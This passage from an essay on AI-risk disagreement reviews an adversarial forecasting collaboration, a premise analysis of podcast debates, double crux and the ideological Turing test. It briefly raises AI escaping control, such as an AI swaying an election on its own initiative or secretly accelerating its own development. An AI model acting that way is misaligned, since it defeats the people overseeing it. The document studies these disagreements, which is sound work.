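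Most questions that mattered to one group didn't matter to the other. The concerned group's median estimate would fall to 2% if experts it chose agreed on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem (how to make AI pursue the goals people intend). The sceptics' median wouldn't change. The sceptics were more interested in whether anyone would develop technology capable of killing everyone, and whether an AI system would influence an election on its own initiative.

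People in the same group sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same event. One question asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make them more worried, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that very powerful AI had arrived. Before two people argue about whether AI will produce explosive growth, they should check that they agree about what it would mean for the risk.

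Many of the answers were also unstable. The concerned group answered one question about two deadly AI incidents twice. The incidents would have raised the group's median estimate to 37% in the version that took about ten minutes, but lowered it to 17% in the version that took about an hour.

### Waiting for one's own side to move

For each group, the question with the highest value of information among those that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates. If the researchers said so, the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 6%, but the sceptics' median would stay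 the same.

This could be group loyalty or reasonable trust in what their peers had learned. Rosenberg and colleagues think trust is more likely, though their study can't separate the two.

A follow-up study could ask the concerned participants what they would think if the five alignment researchers had halved their estimates after reading a particular result, and then what they would think of the same result if the five had ignored it. Participants who revise only when the five do are relying on the researchers' judgement, which may be reasonable if the result is hard to assess. If they would follow the five even without a new result or argument, loyalty becomes a more plausible explanation.

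### A policy forecast inside a risk estimate

Rosenberg and colleagues list four subjects on which the groups differed most: how long it will take AI to far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems will develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it will remain to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Predicting society's response is partly a forecast of policy.

Sceptics expected governments and companies to notice harmful AI and restrain it. One of them compared humanity to an immune system. Concerned participants replied that governments usually regulate after an accident, and that efforts to control nuclear weapons and climate change had fallen short. The sceptics gave a 20% chance, and the concerned group a 4% chance, that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely because of a coordinated decision, cost or some other reason.

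One sceptic, whom the report calls James, noticed that his estimate of the risk was low partly because other people's estimates were high. He reasoned that safety researchers will probably make progress because they are worried, so he needn't worry as much. Anyone who cited his estimate to argue that safety research is unnecessary would be undermining one of his reasons for the estimate.

Suppose the sceptics thought the risk would be 20% if nobody responded to the danger. To get to 0.12%, they would have to believe that the response would remove more than 99% of that risk. Hardly anyone has that much faith in governments, so the expected response can't account for the whole gap, and the groups must also disagree about how dangerous AI would be without further controls.

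The study doesn't provide that conditional estimate. Its policy questions covered only particular measures by 2030. The answers also aren't estimates of what those measures would cause, because most participants seem to have treated a new law partly as a sign of what had been happening in the world.

The concerned participants also seem to have underestimated how much policy would affect their estimates of AI risk. Many expected to revise those estimates little if governments adopted particular measures. But several of them lowered their estimates substantially during the project because politicians were paying more attention to AI, before any of those measures had passed.

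### Why so little changed

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the groups had different worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and predictions of sudden upheaval are usually wrong. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone, while the concerned group thought it was that people will survive alongside something much cleverer than themselves.

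The transcript of a call between Blake and Wesley, a concerned participant, illustrates the difference. Blake said existing safeguards didn't look sufficient to him and he didn't know whether anyone would invent better ones in time. Wesley thought humanity would have about an even chance if nobody did. He couldn't see how Blake's doubts fitted with an estimate of one in a thousand.

If Blake gives an even chance that the safeguards will be inadequate, that fits with his overall estimate only if the chance of catastrophe in that case is 0.2%. Wesley puts it at 50%. So the two disagreed about what happens once safeguards fail. Blake thought the world was so complicated that events would probably take some other course. Wesley asked why nearly all of those other courses should be good.

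The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary argued over whether this was a fault. One suggested that the group's position explained it, since anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain why, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with a good forecasting record is probably not good enough.

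That reply has some force, but less than it seems, because the institute chose sceptics who had already discussed AI risk in 2022 and kept their estimates below 1%. Suppose people chosen this way had a 70% chance of keeping their estimates if the argument was sound and a 95% chance if it wasn't. The fact that they kept them would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4 against the argument. Their good record also comes from questions that were mostly settled within two years, and superforecasters in the same tournament badly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

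The same commenter raised the question of motives. If AI safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster would lose little by raising their estimate from 0.1% to 2%. The safety researchers plausibly have more at stake, but the study didn't measure anyone's motives.

The selection of participants must explain some of the result. The institute recruited people because they disagreed strongly and had kept disagreeing, so it should have expected them to be hard to persuade. The arrangements also differed between the two sides. The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous, questioned outside experts on AI risk, and put in more than twice as many hours. The study was therefore a better test of whether the case for concern persuades sceptics than of whether the sceptics' case persuades anyone else. With 22 people,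 it also provides little evidence about how a less committed group would respond.

### Sorting the premises

An adversarial collaboration needs willing opponents and a great deal of their time. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, instead compared arguments that people had already made in public. They took 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an interview programme popular with people in technology, and used AI language models to extract what guests had said about AI's risks. They then broke each argument into premises of five types. Here is an example of each type from the debate about licensing and AI tests:

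- **Fact:** the Zero Energy range had no human defenders.
- **Forecast:** AI with dangerous capability will arrive by 2100.
- **Definition:** a model that benefited from a faulty router has still "solved" the range.
- **Causal belief:** inspections would stop companies from releasing dangerous models.
- **Evaluation:** a small cut in the risk is worth some years of slower medical research.

Once people know what type of disagreement they have, they can decide what to do next. They can look up a fact, wait to see whether a forecast comes true, or test a causal belief. If they define a word differently, they can agree to use a separate word for each meaning. If they disagree about an evaluation, more research on AI may not help, and they may have to bargain.

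The language models also supplied premises that a speaker's argument needed but the speaker had not stated. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one of these. The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, checked whether one person could hold both conclusions, and if not, looked for the premises that clashed. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear once a root disagreement was settled.

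One pair is Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody will be able to control superintelligent AI. LeCun concluded that people have overstated the catastrophic risks and can manage them by developing AI gradually. He argued that inventors have always found countermeasures to new technology, that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AI much as filters block spam, and that breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage.

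Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without faults for a hundred years or more, while the system changed its own code and malicious people tried to exploit it. The language models added a premise he hadn't stated, that no complex software has ever stayed free of faults indefinitely. He also said that an existential risk allows no second chance.

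The comparison found three root disagreements:

- Will AI's abilities grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (a forecast)
- Can many well-behaved AI systems make a catastrophic failure recoverable? (a causal belief)
- Does the history of countermeasures apply to disasters that nobody can recover from? (a fact)

Four other disagreements depended on the first of these. LeCun and Yampolskiy did not disagree about values, since both regard human extinction as unacceptable.

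This breakdown is useful, but some of its labels are debatable. The third question is hardly a matter of fact, because there is no record of unrecoverable disasters to consult. The two conclusions are also less opposed than they look, since a person could believe both that nobody can guarantee permanent control of AI and that the risk is manageable. Airlines, for example, can't guarantee that a plane will never crash, but they manage the risk well enough for most people to fly. LeCun and Yampolskiy may therefore disagree partly about how safe is safe enough, which involves values after all.

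Koçak and colleagues repeated the comparison for thousands of pairs in three debates. The table gives each type's share of the disagreements, with its share of the premises in brackets.

| Debate | Causal beliefs | Forecasts | Facts | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 40% (29%) | 26% (11%) | 19% (39%) | 11% (17%) |
| Jobs | 38% (29%) | 48% (19%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (16%) |
| AI companionship | 42% (24%) | 11% (12%) | 7% (34%) | 33% (26%) |

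Guests stated many facts about AI but seldom disagreed about them. In the debate about existential risk, two thirds of the disagreements were about causal beliefs and forecasts. Values mattered more in the debate about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes them, argued that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute that, but he thought contact with real people was better in itself.

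Definitions, such as what counts as a genuine relationship, also came up more often than expected in the companionship debate. But that debate had only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, and the excess for both values and definitions could be due to chance. Causal beliefs were still the largest source of disagreement there.

The method has other weaknesses. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of the public or of experts, and this programme's guests lean towards science and technology. They were answering an interviewer, not each other, so some of the clashes might have disappeared after one clarifying question. The models also filled in missing premises on the assumption that each speaker was coherent, which could make a muddled argument look better than it was. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which is reassuring about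 the extraction, but deciding whether two premises clash, and over what, is a separate, harder step.

The biggest difficulty is that people's stated reasons may not be their real ones. Someone who doubts the danger because he dislikes regulation will instead say on a podcast that AI will develop gradually and that countermeasures will work. The models will correctly classify these claims as a forecast and a causal belief. Solution aversion could still strongly influence a debate that consists almost entirely of factual claims.

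Koçak and colleagues point out that the adversarial collaboration also found little moral conflict. But its participants were estimating a probability, which gave them little reason to argue about values. A study of whether people should accept a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for faster medical research would probably have found more moral conflict.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, an American non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, developed a procedure called double crux for two people who disagree. They look for one question that is a crux for both of them, so that the answer would change one person's mind or the other's. Ruth and Daniel could use it on the licensing law:

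1. They agree on a precise disagreement, such as whether Congress should pass this law.
2. Each privately lists the beliefs that would change their own conclusion if they turned out to be false.
3. They compare lists. Ruth has written that inspectors can recognise a dangerous model before release, and Daniel has written that they can't.
4. Each imagines losing the point. Would Daniel support the law if a trial showed that inspectors caught nine dangerous models out of ten? Would Ruth oppose it if they caught one?
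5. If both say yes, they stop arguing about the law and look for evidence about inspectors. If either says no, they go back to their lists.

The fourth step is the most useful for detecting motivated reasoning. If Daniel finds that he would still oppose the law, poor inspection was never his main reason, and he can look for the real one. It may be a good reason, such as the cost.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how well this can work in principle. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. By the end of 2030 they will know whether the growth happened, and they will then agree almost completely about the risk.

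Gregory Lewis objected in a 2017 essay, *Contra double crux*, that people usually hold a considered belief for many reasons, so losing any one of them wouldn't change their mind. Daniel might oppose the law because of poor inspectors, slower research and companies moving abroad. If any two of these would be enough for him to oppose it, he has no single crux, and the procedure could lead him to invent one.

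No controlled trial appears to have tested whether double crux resolves disagreements or makes beliefs more accurate. The closest thing to a test on AI risk is the institute's collaboration, in which moderators held about 35 hour-long calls where opponents looked for cruxes together. The best crux they found was expected to narrow their disagreement by about one percentage point. But most of the cruxes had to be questions that would be answered by 2030, which double crux doesn't require. Wesley told Blake he thought forecasts couldn't resolve most of their disagreements.

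### The ideological Turing test

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in 2011 to check whether people understand the views they reject. It adapts Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Daniel would write a short case for the licensing law as though he supported it, and several real supporters would write their own. Other supporters would then read all the cases with the names removed and try to pick out Daniel's. If they did no better than guessing, Daniel would pass. Ruth would take the same test by writing a case against the law.

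Charlotte Brand, Daniel Brady and Tom Stafford tried a version of the Ideological Turing Test in Britain with about 1,200 people who disagreed about COVID-19 vaccines, veganism or Brexit. Participants gave reasons for their own side and for the other side, and opponents rated the reasons. Many people could give reasons that their opponents agreed with. Those who could were less likely to think of their opponents as ignorant, immoral or irrational, though the study can't show whether understanding causes respect or the reverse.

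The participants in the adversarial collaboration did something similar when they listed the best arguments for each side. The sceptics described the concerned group's case much as that group did itself, and vice versa. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, knowing who had written what, so the test was easier than Caplan's.

A reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list omitted the argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics may therefore have missed the most direct reply to their own favourite argument, which was that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. But only one concerned participant seems to have given the omitted argument in the survey, so the sceptics may have been listing the arguments they had heard most.

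The test is mainly useful for ruling out misunderstanding as the cause of a disagreement, so that people can look for another cause. Passing it doesn't bring people's estimates together. After eight weeks, each group could explain the other's case, but their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150.

### Opposed forecasts and shared policies

People who disagree about AI risk can sometimes still agree on what to do. Two widely read publications from April 2025 made nearly opposite forecasts. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, described a future in which AI takes over AI research within a few years and soon far exceeds human abilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change the world over decades, as electricity did, and that people could stay in control of it.

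Later that year, authors of both published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk*, called *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed on several points about policy:

- People should not let AI systems make important decisions or control critical systems.
- Transparency, audits and reporting by AI companies are beneficial.
- Governments should build the capacity to follow and understand what the industry is doing.
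- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- Governments should watch for any company that secretly uses AI to improve AI very rapidly, which would be dangerous.

They also agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if it came to match people at nearly everything in the next few years, and that it will remain a normal technology until then. They disagree mainly about how likely such AI is to arrive that soon. Both sides accept that nobody has yet solved the alignment problem.

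People who disagree about the risk can agree most easily on cheap policies. Given the median forecasts in the adversarial collaboration, both groups should support a measure that would remove a tenth of the risk and cost 0.006% of the loss from a catastrophe. If it cost 1% of that loss, only the concerned group should support it. Reporting rules and better-informed officials are fairly cheap, and they would be useful against fraud and cyberattacks even if AI never threatened anyone's survival.

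The shared list leaves out binding limits on AI development like the ones Miriam is considering, which cost much more. It is also too brief to show some disagreements. For example, two people can both favour audits while one wants them to be voluntary and the other wants a regulator to block any model that fails. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued against trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, and preferred to make society more resilient to misuse. Someone who expects AI to exceed human abilities within a few years has much more reason to want limits on who can build it.
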